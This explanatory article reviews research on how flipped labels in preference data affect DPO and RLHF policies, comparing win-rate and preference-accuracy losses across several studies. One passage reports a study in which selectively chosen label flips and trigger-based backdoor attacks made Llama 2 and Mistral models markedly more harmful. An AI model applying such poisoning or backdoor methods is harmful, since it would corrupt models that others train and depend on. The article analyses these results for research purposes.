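# How modest label noise in preference data affects policy win rate and reward accuracy

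## What do label noise, reward accuracy and win rate measure?

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use them to tune a language model after its initial training on text, so that it produces responses that people, or AI systems standing in for people, favor. Some of the records are wrong, and these errors are called label noise. To study their effect, researchers swap the preferred and rejected responses in a known share of the training comparisons. That share is the flip rate, ε.

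Two metrics measure the harm from label noise. Preference accuracy is how often the tuned system ranks two existing responses in the right order. Win rate is how often a judge prefers the tuned model's responses to another model's. The two need not change together, and in several experiments flipped labels lowered win rate more than accuracy.

### From one comparison to a tuned model

Suppose a prompt asks why sunsets are red. A model writes two responses, one correct and one fluent but mistaken, and an annotator marks the correct one as preferred. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), preference datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses, and a label for the preferred one. The record is the same whether the annotator was sure, guessed between two equally good responses, or misclicked. It also doesn't show whether the annotator chose the wrong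 response or an experimenter swapped the two afterwards.

The older way of using the record is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin by fine-tuning a pretrained model on examples of good responses. The result is the reference policy, π₀. A "policy" here is simply a language model, seen as a rule that gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). Next they train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to labels:

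P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y⁺ is the response that the label marks as better, y⁻ is the rejected one, and ≻ means "is preferred to". The function σ turns any number into a probability. The difference inside it is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the average loss, −log σ(margin), over the dataset. A comparison that the reward model orders correctly with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.05, which rises to 3.05 if its label is swapped.

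Reinforcement learning then tunes the policy against the reward model. The policy π starts as a copy of π₀, and training looks for the π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E is the average over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over those responses. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, in units called nats. "Optimization pressure" refers to this distance. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes it. Without the penalty, training would push the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

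*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. For a given reward r, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the margin. Putting that margin into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that contains only the policy and its reference:

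L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

The average is now over the training comparisons. The policy's implicit reward for a response is β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), which is positive if tuning has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

β varies widely between studies. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) used 0.5, while *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) used 0.01. A margin of 1 therefore requires the log ratios of the two responses to differ by 2 nats in the first study and 100 nats in the second. Readers can compare how the two studies' policies order responses, but not the raw size of their margins.

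The two routes also train on different text. RLHF scores text that the policy writes during training, while DPO uses only the recorded responses and changes the rest of the policy's output as a side effect.

### What the two yardsticks count

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons (those not used in training) that a reward model or a DPO policy's implicit reward ranks in the same order as the label. Random guessing scores 50%. The size of the reward margin doesn't affect the score, so a margin of 0.01 that agrees with the label counts as much as a margin of 3.

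A policy's win rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's newly generated response to an opponent's, with ties counting one half where the study says so. A win rate is meaningful only when the opponent and the judge are specified. Gao and colleagues compared each tuned policy with the reference policy. Their judge was a gold reward model, a larger model that they treated as the true standard of quality and that had also supplied the correct labels. Luo and colleagues used a harder opponent, the clean-label policy, which was trained in the same way on the same data but with no injected flips. Their judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly available reward model. They used 2,000 prompts and counted ties as one half.

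In the first study, a win rate of 50% therefore means the policy is no better than before preference training; in the second, it means the policy is as good as one trained without injected flips. The win rate depends on the opponent even when no labels are flipped. After one pass over the data, Luo and colleagues' DPO policy had a win rate of 37.8% against the version trained for two passes, but it would have scored 50% against a copy of itself. The choice of opponent also affects how many points the win rate falls for a given decline in quality.

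Win rate has some theoretical support as the primary measure. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two conditions for any score based only on preference data. First, with a single prompt and a single response on each side, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. Second, the score must weight each prompt, and each response from the model or its opponent, in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only win rate, or a variant that rescales the judge's probabilities without changing their order, meets both conditions. Preference accuracy fails the second because a test comparison may consist of two responses that the policy would almost never write. The proof does not establish which judge to use, however, and a judge that favors long answers will produce a win rate that rewards length.

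This invented example calculates reward accuracy and win rate for a DPO policy with β = 0.1. The policy scores the two recorded responses in each of five held-out comparisons, then writes its own response to each of the five prompts. The log ratios are log( π / π₀ ) for the recorded responses, and the opponent for the win rate is the reference policy.

| Prompt | Log ratio, preferred response | Log ratio, rejected response | Reward margin | Ordered as labeled? | Judge's verdict on the policy's own response |
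|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −6 | +1.0 | yes | win |
| 2 | −3 | −8 | +0.5 | yes | loss |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | +0.1 | yes | tie |
| 4 | −5 | −2 | −0.3 | no | win |
| 5 | −1 | −9 | +0.8 | yes | win |

The policy orders four of the five comparisons as labeled, so its preference accuracy is 80%. It has three wins and one tie, so its win rate is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. The two measures can differ on the same prompt. On prompt 2, the policy ranks the recorded responses correctly but writes a worse response than its opponent. On prompt 4, it ranks them incorrectly but writes the better response.

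Suppose a second policy, trained on partly flipped labels, has margins half as large throughout. Halving a margin does not change its sign, so accuracy stays at 80%. If this policy also writes slightly weaker responses, so that prompt 1 goes from a win to a tie and prompt 3 from a tie to a loss, its win rate falls from 70% to 50% (2.5 out of 5).

### Amplification and the ratios that resemble it

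A loss of this shape is amplification: at the same flip rate, a policy loses more points of win rate than points of preference accuracy. With W(ε) for the win rate after training at flip rate ε and A(ε) for the accuracy, amplification is present when

W(0) − W(ε) > A(0) − A(ε)

Both sides of the inequality compare a policy trained on flipped labels with its counterpart trained on clean labels. The flip rate determines which policies to compare but does not otherwise appear in the inequality. Amplification therefore differs from win rate lost per point of noise and accuracy lost per point of noise, which both divide by the amount of noise.

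Suppose that flipping 10% of the labels lowers win rate by 6 points and reward accuracy by 2 points. Win rate then falls by 0.6 points per point of noise, and accuracy by 0.2. Both ratios are below one, so training looks fairly robust by that standard, but there is still amplification because win rate falls more than accuracy. In another experiment, the same flips might lower both measures by 15 points. Both ratios would then be a steep 1.5, but there would be no amplification because the two losses are equal.

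In the best-known result in this literature, Gao and colleagues found that a 10-point increase in label noise can lower win rate by 30 points, though they saw this slope only at noise rates above 40%. The result relates win rate to noise and not to reward accuracy, so it cannot show amplification on its own.

Later papers have also blurred the result's units. Gao and colleagues reported it in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a 10% increase in flipping and a 30% decrease in win rate, and *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same wording. Read literally, this wording describes relative changes, which is a different claim. A 10% increase takes a 20% noise rate to 22%, while a ten-point increase takes it to 30%. An 80% win rate falls to 56% if it drops by 30%, and to 50% if it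 drops by 30 points. "Point" below always means one percentage point.

### Noise already in the data

Experimenters who deliberately flip labels usually start with data that already contains errors. These existing errors are called natural noise, and their rate is hard to determine. Gao and colleagues collected measurements from earlier papers of how often labels disagree with a reference standard, such as expert opinion. Most of the measured rates fall between 20% and 40%, whether the labels come from crowd workers, AI judges or reward models.

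In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that searches for mislabeled examples, on five public datasets. Their estimates vary much more widely than the earlier ones.

| Data | Labels from | Estimated noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (multi-turn questions) | people | 19–37% | Gao and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | AI judges | 15–34% | Gao and colleagues |
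| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | reward models | 21–27% | Gao and colleagues |
| WebGPT (question answering) | reward models | 35% | Gao and colleagues |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | people | 47.8% | Pan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic dialogues) | people | 39.0% | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% | Pan and colleagues |
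| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.4% | Pan and colleagues |

The figures in the lower half are rough estimates despite their decimals, because Cleanlab flags suspected errors, not confirmed ones. Pan and colleagues also treat each response as having its own score, whereas the labels in SHP and HH-RLHF come from choices between two responses. A mediocre response that beat a bad one may look mislabeled when judged alone, which could account for part of the very high figures for those two datasets. The low figure for UltraFeedback is also uncertain, because an AI labeler can be consistent and still be wrong by human standards.

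When annotators disagree, it does not always mean that one of them is wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to research in which disagreement reflects ambiguous wording or a real difference in values. The standard method instead treats disagreement as random scatter around one fixed preference, which enough labels will average away. Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how the same person scored pairs of similar prompts. The median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs, and the median annotator in PluriHarms on about a third. These are not flip rates, since similar prompts can deserve different scores, but they make it doubtful that every comparison has a single true label against which to count errors.

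Whatever the natural rate is, injected noise does not simply add to it. Most experiments use random flips, which strike every comparison with the same probability whatever its content, and some of these land on labels that were already wrong and put them right. Say that 250 of 1,000 comparisons are wrong and an experimenter flips 10% of the whole set at random. About 25 of the wrong labels become correct and about 75 of the correct ones become wrong, which leaves 300 errors. In general, a natural rate a and an injected rate b give a total of

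a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

and 25% with 10% makes 30%. Xu and colleagues use the same arithmetic for the probability of a single label, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the probability of that label before any flip. They let ε vary from one comparison to the next. The simple total holds only if the injected flips are independent of the natural errors, and it assumes that every pair has a better response. Swapping the label on two equally good responses makes the data no more wrong than before.

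The injected flips therefore raise total noise by b(1 − 2a), which is less than b whenever the data contain natural errors. At a natural error rate of 25%, every ten points of injected flips raise total noise by five points. At the 39% that Pan and colleagues estimate for HH-RLHF, they raise it by about two, and at 50% they would add nothing because the labels would already be random.

The same flip rate can therefore mean different amounts of total error in different studies. In Gao and colleagues' study, a gold reward model defines the correct labels, so there is no natural noise and the injected rate is the total error rate. Luo and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback. Their 10% condition contains about 15% wrong labels if Pan and colleagues' estimate of the dataset's natural error rate is right, and about 30% if the natural rate is closer to 25%. The clean-label policy they compare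 against learned from the same natural errors, so a win rate against it measures only the effect of the added flips.

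## How much win rate is lost at each level of noise?

The claim that a ten-point increase in label noise can lower win rate by thirty points comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained small language models on comparisons with error rates from 5% to 50%. Win rate fell slowly over most of that range and steeply at the highest error rates, where the thirty-point drop occurred. The effect of the first few percent of flipped labels is much less certain, because the losses are about as large as the measurement error.

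### From 5% to 50% noise

Gao and colleagues used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation. For each task, they fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) as the reference policy and trained T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) on human comparisons to serve as the gold reward model. They did not use the human labels after that.

The reference policy generated eight responses to each training prompt, and the researchers grouped them at random into four pairs. The gold reward model's scores determined the correct label for each pair. The researchers corrupted a set share of these labels and trained a policy on the data with DPO (β = 0.5). The gold reward model then compared the policy's responses with the reference policy's on held-out prompts. They ran each condition with 5 to 10 random seeds.

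The labels went wrong in one of three ways:

- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / γ ), where r is the gold score. Most errors fall on pairs with similar scores, as they might with an annotator who hesitates between two good responses.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error, with standard deviation δ, to each response's score and prefers the response with the higher total. It imitates a reward model that has learned the gold scores imperfectly.

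To make the three comparable, the researchers raised γ and δ in small steps until the share of wrong labels in a sample of 1,000 examples reached the target. For summarization, a 10% noise rate required γ = 0.4. At that setting, 44% of pairs whose scores differ by 0.1 get the wrong label, compared with 8% of pairs that differ by 1 and less than 1% of pairs that differ by 2. A 40% noise rate required γ = 3.9, which mislabels 44% of pairs that differ by 1.

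| Noise rate | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Falls by less than 10 points per 10 points of noise |
| Above 40% | Falls by 20 to 30 points per 10 points of noise |
| 45% | Still above 50% |
| 50% | Below 50% |

The pattern was the same for both tasks, and at any given noise rate the three kinds of noise lowered win rate by about the same amount. Neither a heavier KL penalty nor more dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) generally reduced the decline. Discarding pairs with close scores helped only against stochastic and Gaussian noise.

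The end of the curve follows from the DPO loss. At a noise rate of 50%, random noise turns each label into a coin toss. If the policy's margin on a comparison is m, the expected loss is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

which is smallest at m = 0. The reference policy already has a margin of zero on every comparison, because its implicit reward for any response is β log 1 = 0. Training therefore has nothing to gain, on average, by moving away from it, and a policy that stays where it started should win about half the time.

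Gao and colleagues found that a policy trained on random preferences beat the reference policy somewhat less than half the time, and concluded that such training is harmful. That is plausible, since a finite set of random labels contains accidental patterns, and a policy that learns them changes in ways unrelated to quality. The scoring method may also lower the win rate. A win requires a strictly higher gold score, so a tie counts as a loss, and even an exact copy of the reference policy would score below 50% if the two sometimes wrote the same response.

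This endpoint limits how steep the rest of the curve can be. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so a policy can lose at most about 50 points over 50 points of noise, an average of one point of win rate per point of noise. A slope of three can hold only over a short stretch, and here it comes last, because wrong labels must be nearly as common as correct ones before they cancel most of the signal. If the curve loses 20 to 30 points over the last ten points of noise and finishes just under 50%, the win rate at 40% noise must have been roughly 70% to 80%, which means the policies were still doing well.

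The experiment used only DPO and policies that were small even for 2024. Gao and colleagues expected the results to carry over to other training methods and larger models but did not test this. The same judge supplied the labels and evaluated the policies, so the policies were judged by the standard they had been trained toward. A different judge would also disagree with some of the labels.

### The headline without its range

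Gao and colleagues report in their abstract that a 10-point increase in the noise rate can lower win rate by 30 points. They don't give the noise rates at which this holds there, which has made it easy for later papers to omit them too. Xu and colleagues cite the figure in their introduction as a general reason to worry about flipped preferences, but they test flip rates of 10% to 40%, and the steep drop appeared at rates above 40%.

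On the measured curve, flipping 10% of clean labels lowers win rate by less than 10 points, but the figure suggests a 30-point drop if it is given without the range it applies to.

Many real datasets have natural noise rates of 20% to 40%, but flipping 10% of their labels at random would not cause the large losses on the steep part of the curve. In a dataset with 40% noise, it would raise total noise by only two points, to 42%. Even if each added point of noise lowers win rate by three points, the expected loss is about six points. Ten more points of total noise would make the labels worthless and could well lower win rate by 20 to 30 points, but an experimenter would have to flip half the labels to add that much.

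### The first few percent of flips

Results for data with 1% to 10% of labels flipped are more useful to developers whose data is fairly clean. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) provides some, from experiments that flipped 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback at random. The paper compares its method, also called PLC-DPO, with five other DPO variants, most of them designed for unreliable labels. PLC-DPO uses the policy's own reward margins to estimate whether each label is right, reversed or close to a tie, and adjusts the training signal to match.

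The policies started from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Skywork-Reward-V2 judged their responses to the 80 Vicuna benchmark prompts against those of a plain DPO policy trained without injected flips. The 0% column in this table comes from the paper's main results for the same model and benchmark.

| Method | 0% flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 54.4 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| γ-PO | 52.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
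| Dr.DPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

On average, the six methods lost about 4 points of win rate with 5% of labels flipped and 6 points with 10% flipped. Taken at face value, this is close to one point of win rate per percentage point of flipped labels up to 5%, and somewhat less from 5% to 10%.

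The test is too small to support that reading. With 80 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or about 5.6 points. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 7.9 points if they are independent, and probably a little less here because the policies answered the same prompts. No method's loss at 5% or 10% flips reaches twice that standard error, although RE-PO's comes close. ROPO's win rate rises by ten points between 10% and 20% flips, which is probably due to chance because extra flips are unlikely to improve a policy.

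Win rates also vary between training runs. Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO on unflipped labels with three random seeds and compared each policy with the one from the first seed. On Vicuna, the average win rate was 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The first policy should score 50% against itself, so the other two must have averaged about 37%. Changing the seed therefore lowered the win rate by about 13 points, a larger drop than five of the six methods showed at either 5% or 10% flips. On a larger set of 2,000 prompts, the same calculation gives a drop of about 5 points. Using more prompts reduces the uncertainty, but an experiment also needs several training runs at each flip rate.

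The table also has no row for plain DPO, the method whose sensitivity is in question. Plain DPO appears only as the opponent, trained without injected flips. The results therefore show how variants of DPO respond to flips, and plain DPO may well lose more win rate.

The size of the losses is easier to interpret when compared with how far a policy could fall. Before preference training, the same model won only 5% of the Vicuna comparisons against plain DPO, so a policy that lost all the benefit of preference training would drop to about that level. At 30% flips, rDPO had lost a little over half of that benefit. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a policy that lost all the benefit would drop to about 50%.

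The second is how many labels were already wrong before noise was added. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, an independent reward model from the same Skywork series disagreed with the original label 22.9% of the time. If those disagreements count as errors, the 5% and 10% conditions raise total noise to only about 26% and 28%. The 30% condition raises it to about 39%, close to where the curve from the earlier experiment becomes steep.

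Cho and colleagues tested the same policies on six other sets of prompts, most of them much larger. They present those results in charts with each axis scaled to the best and worst method at that flip rate. The charts show how the methods rank, but the scaling makes it hard to measure how much each one lost.

They offer indirect evidence about plain DPO at higher flip rates. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, each method faced a plain DPO policy trained on the same flipped labels. PLC-DPO's average win rate over three sets of prompts rose as the labels got worse:

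| Training data | 0% flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar-60k | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |

Bad labels are unlikely to have improved PLC-DPO, so its win rate against plain DPO more likely rose because plain DPO declined faster. On both datasets, about half or more of the rise occurs between 20% and 30% flips. Plain DPO's decline therefore seems to accelerate, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. However, these figures compare two policies that both trained on bad labels, so they do not measure how much win rate either one lost.

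Measuring the loss reliably at low flip rates would require a much larger test. Detecting a three-point loss at twice its standard error would take about 2,200 prompts for each policy, before allowing for differences between training runs. Luo and colleagues' comparison of flipped-label and clean-label policies comes close, with 2,000 prompts.

Xu and colleagues compared policies trained from Pythia-1B with the reference policy on 1,000 prompts. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell from 67.0% with no injected label flips to 60.1% with 10% of labels flipped. This loss of 6.9 points is about three times its standard error, but the flips may not be its only cause. Xu and colleagues report that the runs with injected flips used a subset of about 42,000 comparisons with clear differences in score, while the run without them used all 61,000.

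### Which labels are wrong

Xu and colleagues ran the same test on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which newer and better responses replace the original preferred ones. Flipping 10% of the preference labels reduced DPO's win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%, a loss of 53 points that left the policy worse than the model it started from.

This is far more than the curve for random noise would predict, but these flips were not random. A small model gave each comparison a flip score based on features of the two responses, such as their length, and the researchers reversed the labels of comparisons that scored above a threshold. They suggest the damage was so severe because the preferred and rejected responses in HH Golden come from distinct sources, which makes it easy for DPO to learn the wrong pattern thoroughly.

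How the flips cluster probably also matters. In all three kinds of noise that Gao and colleagues tested, the correct label is more likely than the wrong one, even for the closest pairs, as long as the noise rate is below 50%. With enough similar comparisons, the correct labels outnumber the errors. In the HH Golden test, comparisons with certain features always received the wrong label, so a policy could learn from them that the worse response was better. The finding that the type of noise makes little difference may therefore apply only to errors that leave the correct label in the majority. The HH Golden result comes from a single small model and needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the drop.

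Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, compared random label flips with the extreme case of deliberate sabotage, in which an attacker selects flips for their influence on training. They used DPO to train models with about 7 billion parameters on roughly 42,500 comparisons about harmless behavior, then measured how harmful the models' responses to 200 test prompts were.

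With Mistral 7B, flipping a selected 25% of the labels did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random, which leaves the labels with no information. By this measure, an attacker who controlled a quarter of the labels could do as much damage as randomizing all of them.

The difference was larger for backdoor attacks, in which the harmful behavior depends on a trigger in the prompt. GPT-4 rated the responses of Llama 2 7B for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the average ratings were:

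| Share of comparisons flipped | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 2.30 | 2.26 | 2.20 | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| Selected flips | 2.28 | 3.42 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.32 |

Flipping 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212), chosen selectively, had the same effect as flipping 4% at random. This equivalence depends on training length. After two passes, the ratings were 2.09 with the selected flips and 2.45 with the random flips. Randomly flipping 1% or less had no visible effect at any stage.

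These results can't be compared directly with a loss of win rate, because Pathmanathan and colleagues measured harmfulness, and a model can become much more harmful on a narrow set of prompts without losing many general comparisons. The backdoor attacks also altered prompts, not only labels. Still, the results show that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee a small effect when someone chooses which labels to flip.

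### Comparisons that are naturally unreliable

Ordinary annotation errors are systematic, though not malicious. People and models tend to repeat the same mistakes, such as trusting a confident explanation that contains a faulty step. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied such errors by having weak supervisors train stronger models.

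In most of the experiments, the supervisor was a small language model that wrote the example responses for the stronger model's initial fine-tuning. A second version of the small model then compared pairs of the stronger model's responses, and the stronger model was trained on those comparisons with DPO for several rounds. The tasks were school-level math problems, database queries and following instructions safely. The stronger models had 7 billion or 70 billion parameters.

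DPO produced little or no improvement over the initial fine-tuning in any of the four combinations of task and models, and in some cases made the model worse. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 35.9% of the math problems after the first round of DPO and 34.1% after the fourth.

The comparisons were at least part of the problem. DPO did improve the same fine-tuned model when Ye and colleagues used an evaluator that always picked the better answer. Training on all of the small model's comparisons gave 32% accuracy on the math problems after one round, while training on only the 15% it was most confident about gave 36%, so adding the other 85% lowered accuracy.

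This contrasts with Gao and colleagues' finding that DPO still helps when 45% of labels are wrong. Near-random comparisons from the small model could explain the difference, but another part of Ye and colleagues' study suggests that its judgments contained useful information. They also used those judgments to decide which of the original example responses to replace with new ones from the stronger model, then repeated the fine-tuning from scratch. Accuracy on the math problems rose from 36.5% after the first round to 38.5% after the third, while replacing examples without consulting the small model reduced performance. This evidence is not conclusive, since judging an old example against a new one may be easier than judging two responses from the same model.

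A more likely explanation is that the errors were systematic. Random errors partly cancel, while repeated errors of the same kind teach the policy a consistent mistake. Results for noise-resistant versions of DPO give this explanation only mixed support. Two of the versions Ye and colleagues tried, cDPO and rDPO, correct for randomly flipped labels. After four rounds, accuracy on the math problems was 35.3% with cDPO, 33.9% with rDPO and 34.1% with plain DPO. cDPO therefore avoided about two-thirds of plain DPO's decline, but rDPO avoided none of it. Neither improved on its first-round accuracy.

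Researchers did not set a flip rate in advance in these experiments, so the results do not add a point to the noise curve. Most also measure the share of correct answers rather than win rate. They do suggest that a curve based on random flips may understate the damage from natural errors at the same rate.

Hurried human comparisons were less harmful. Ye and colleagues paid online workers to compare responses to everyday instructions, allowing 30 seconds to a minute per pair, and collected 1,000 comparisons for each of two rounds of DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model improved at first and then leveled off with a weak KL penalty, and improved slowly with a strong one. These results resembled the earlier ones with unreliable examples but reliable comparisons. The researchers concluded that people can still judge such responses fairly well under time pressure.

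## How far do accuracy and win rate part when both are measured?

In at least three experiments, researchers trained plain DPO policies on clean and on flipped labels and measured both preference accuracy and win rate. In the most careful one, by Luo and colleagues, flipping 10% of the labels lowered win rate by 4.1 points and accuracy by 1.2, while flipping 30% lowered win rate by 15.5 points and accuracy by 1.4. In the other two experiments, win rate fell much further than accuracy on one dataset, but accuracy fell further on two others at the highest flip rates.

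### Random flips against a clean-label opponent

Luo and colleagues started from a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned on example conversations. They trained it on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random and trained three times at each noise level, with different random seeds.

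Each policy then answered the 2,000 test prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. Skywork-Reward-V2 compared the answers with those of three clean-label policies, one per seed, each trained for two passes over the data. The clean-label policies average 50% on this test because every win for one is a loss for another. The researchers measured preference accuracy on held-out comparisons with no injected flips.

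| Flip rate | Accuracy, two passes | Win rate, two passes | Accuracy, one pass | Win rate, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7 | 50.0 | 64.7 | 37.8 |
| 10% | 65.5 | 45.9 | 65.5 | 33.6 |
| 20% | 64.8 | 41.7 | 65.7 | 30.1 |
| 30% | 65.3 | 34.5 | 65.9 | 26.4 |

After two passes, win rate falls by 4.1, 8.3 and 15.5 points at the three flip rates, while accuracy falls by 1.2, 1.9 and 1.4 points. Win rate falls more than accuracy at every flip rate, and the difference grows from 2.9 points to 6.4 and then 14.1. Between 20% and 30% flips, accuracy recovers by half a point while win rate drops by another 7.2.

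Chance would not easily produce differences this large. The smallest loss in win rate, 4.1 points, is nearly four times the standard error of a win rate from 2,000 prompts, which is about 1.1 points. The 2.9-point difference at 10% flips is about three times its standard error, estimated from the variation between seeds, and the differences at 20% and 30% are even clearer. But three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation.

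In policies trained for one pass, accuracy rises with the flip rate, by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points, while win rate falls by 4.2, 7.7 and 11.4 points. The accuracy gain is several times larger than the differences between seeds would suggest, but all the runs share one set of test comparisons, so part of the gain may be specific to that set. Even if the true change in accuracy is zero, measuring accuracy alone could miss an 11-point loss in win rate.

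Luo and colleagues note that accuracy does not track the quality of the generated text in their experiment. After two passes, plain DPO and cDPO (one of the corrected losses) had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rates of the five methods tested.

### Why a ratio of the two losses misleads

After two passes, the ratio of win rate lost to accuracy lost is 3.4 at 10% flips, 4.4 at 20% and 11.1 at 30%. Part of the jump between 20% and 30% arises because accuracy was half a point higher at 30% flips than at 20%. If accuracy had been the same at both, the ratio at 30% would have been 8.2.

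The trouble is the small denominator. Write ΔW and ΔA for the points of win rate and accuracy lost, and s_W and s_A for their standard errors. If the errors are independent and fairly small, the relative error of the ratio R = ΔW / ΔA is roughly

s_R / R ≈ √( (s_W / ΔW)² + (s_A / ΔA)² )

At 30% flips, the variation between seeds gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for the win rate lost (4% of that loss) and 0.26 points for the accuracy lost (18% of that loss). Nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio of win rate lost to accuracy lost therefore comes from accuracy. The data are compatible with an accuracy loss of about 0.9 to 1.9 points (1.4 plus or minus two standard errors), which puts the ratio between 8 and 17.

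The second term grows without limit as ΔA approaches zero, and the ratio stops making sense once accuracy rises. With 30% flips and one pass, the ratio is 11.4 / (−1.2), or −9.5. If accuracy had risen by only 0.1 points, the ratio would have been −114, even though the two measures would have been closer together. Subtracting the accuracy loss from the win-rate loss avoids this problem. The difference is 12.6 points for the actual result and would have been 11.5 for the hypothetical one, so it correctly shows a larger gap in the actual result.

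### Flips that follow a pattern

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a small model chose which labels to flip based on features such as response length. The researchers measured accuracy on test comparisons without injected flips, averaging over five random samples of 1,000 comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies trained from Pythia-1B against the reference policy.

On HH Golden, flipping 10% of the labels cut plain DPO's win rate by 53 points but its accuracy by only 5.4 points, from 98.9% to 93.5%. This is by far the widest gap between the two drops in any of these experiments. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy, lost 35.2 points of win rate and 4.6 points of accuracy. Two corrected losses, ROPO and rDPO, gained win rate at the same flip rate, so the drop in win rate depends on the training method as well as the labels.

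As flips on HH Golden rise from 10% to 40%, plain DPO loses another 34.9 points of accuracy but only 7.2 points of win rate. At 40% flips, win rate is still down more than accuracy from the clean-label run, by 60.2 points against 40.3, because it fell much more over the first 10% of flips.

The result on UltraFeedback was different. With 10% of labels flipped, the policy lost 6.5 points of accuracy and 6.9 of win rate, and with 20% flipped it lost 9.6 and 10.7. A win-rate loss measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about two points, so the accuracy and win-rate losses are effectively equal at each of these noise levels. With 30% flipped, accuracy fell by 12.8 points but win rate by only 2.3, and with 40% flipped they fell by 16.4 and 2.7. The policy trained with 40% flipped ordered only 51.9% of the test comparisons correctly, barely better than guessing, but it still won 64.4%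 of its contests with the reference policy.

The UltraFeedback run without injected flips used more training data than the others, which could distort all of these drops. Comparing only the runs with injected flips avoids this problem, and the pattern remains. Between 10% and 40% flips, accuracy fell by 9.9 points while win rate rose by 4.3 points. ROPO and cDPO, both corrected loss functions, also lost more than 13 points of accuracy between 0% and 40% flips, but their win rates did not fall.

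Xu and colleagues say that generation follows a similar trend to accuracy, but their UltraFeedback figures do not fit that description. It is also unclear why win rate recovered from 56.4% at 20% flips to 64.7% at 30%. The rise is about four standard errors, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to be the cause. The procedure for choosing flips begins with a randomly initialized model, so the kinds of comparisons flipped may have differed between flip rates, and flipping some kinds may harm generation less. Training runs also vary, and the results include no measure of that variation.

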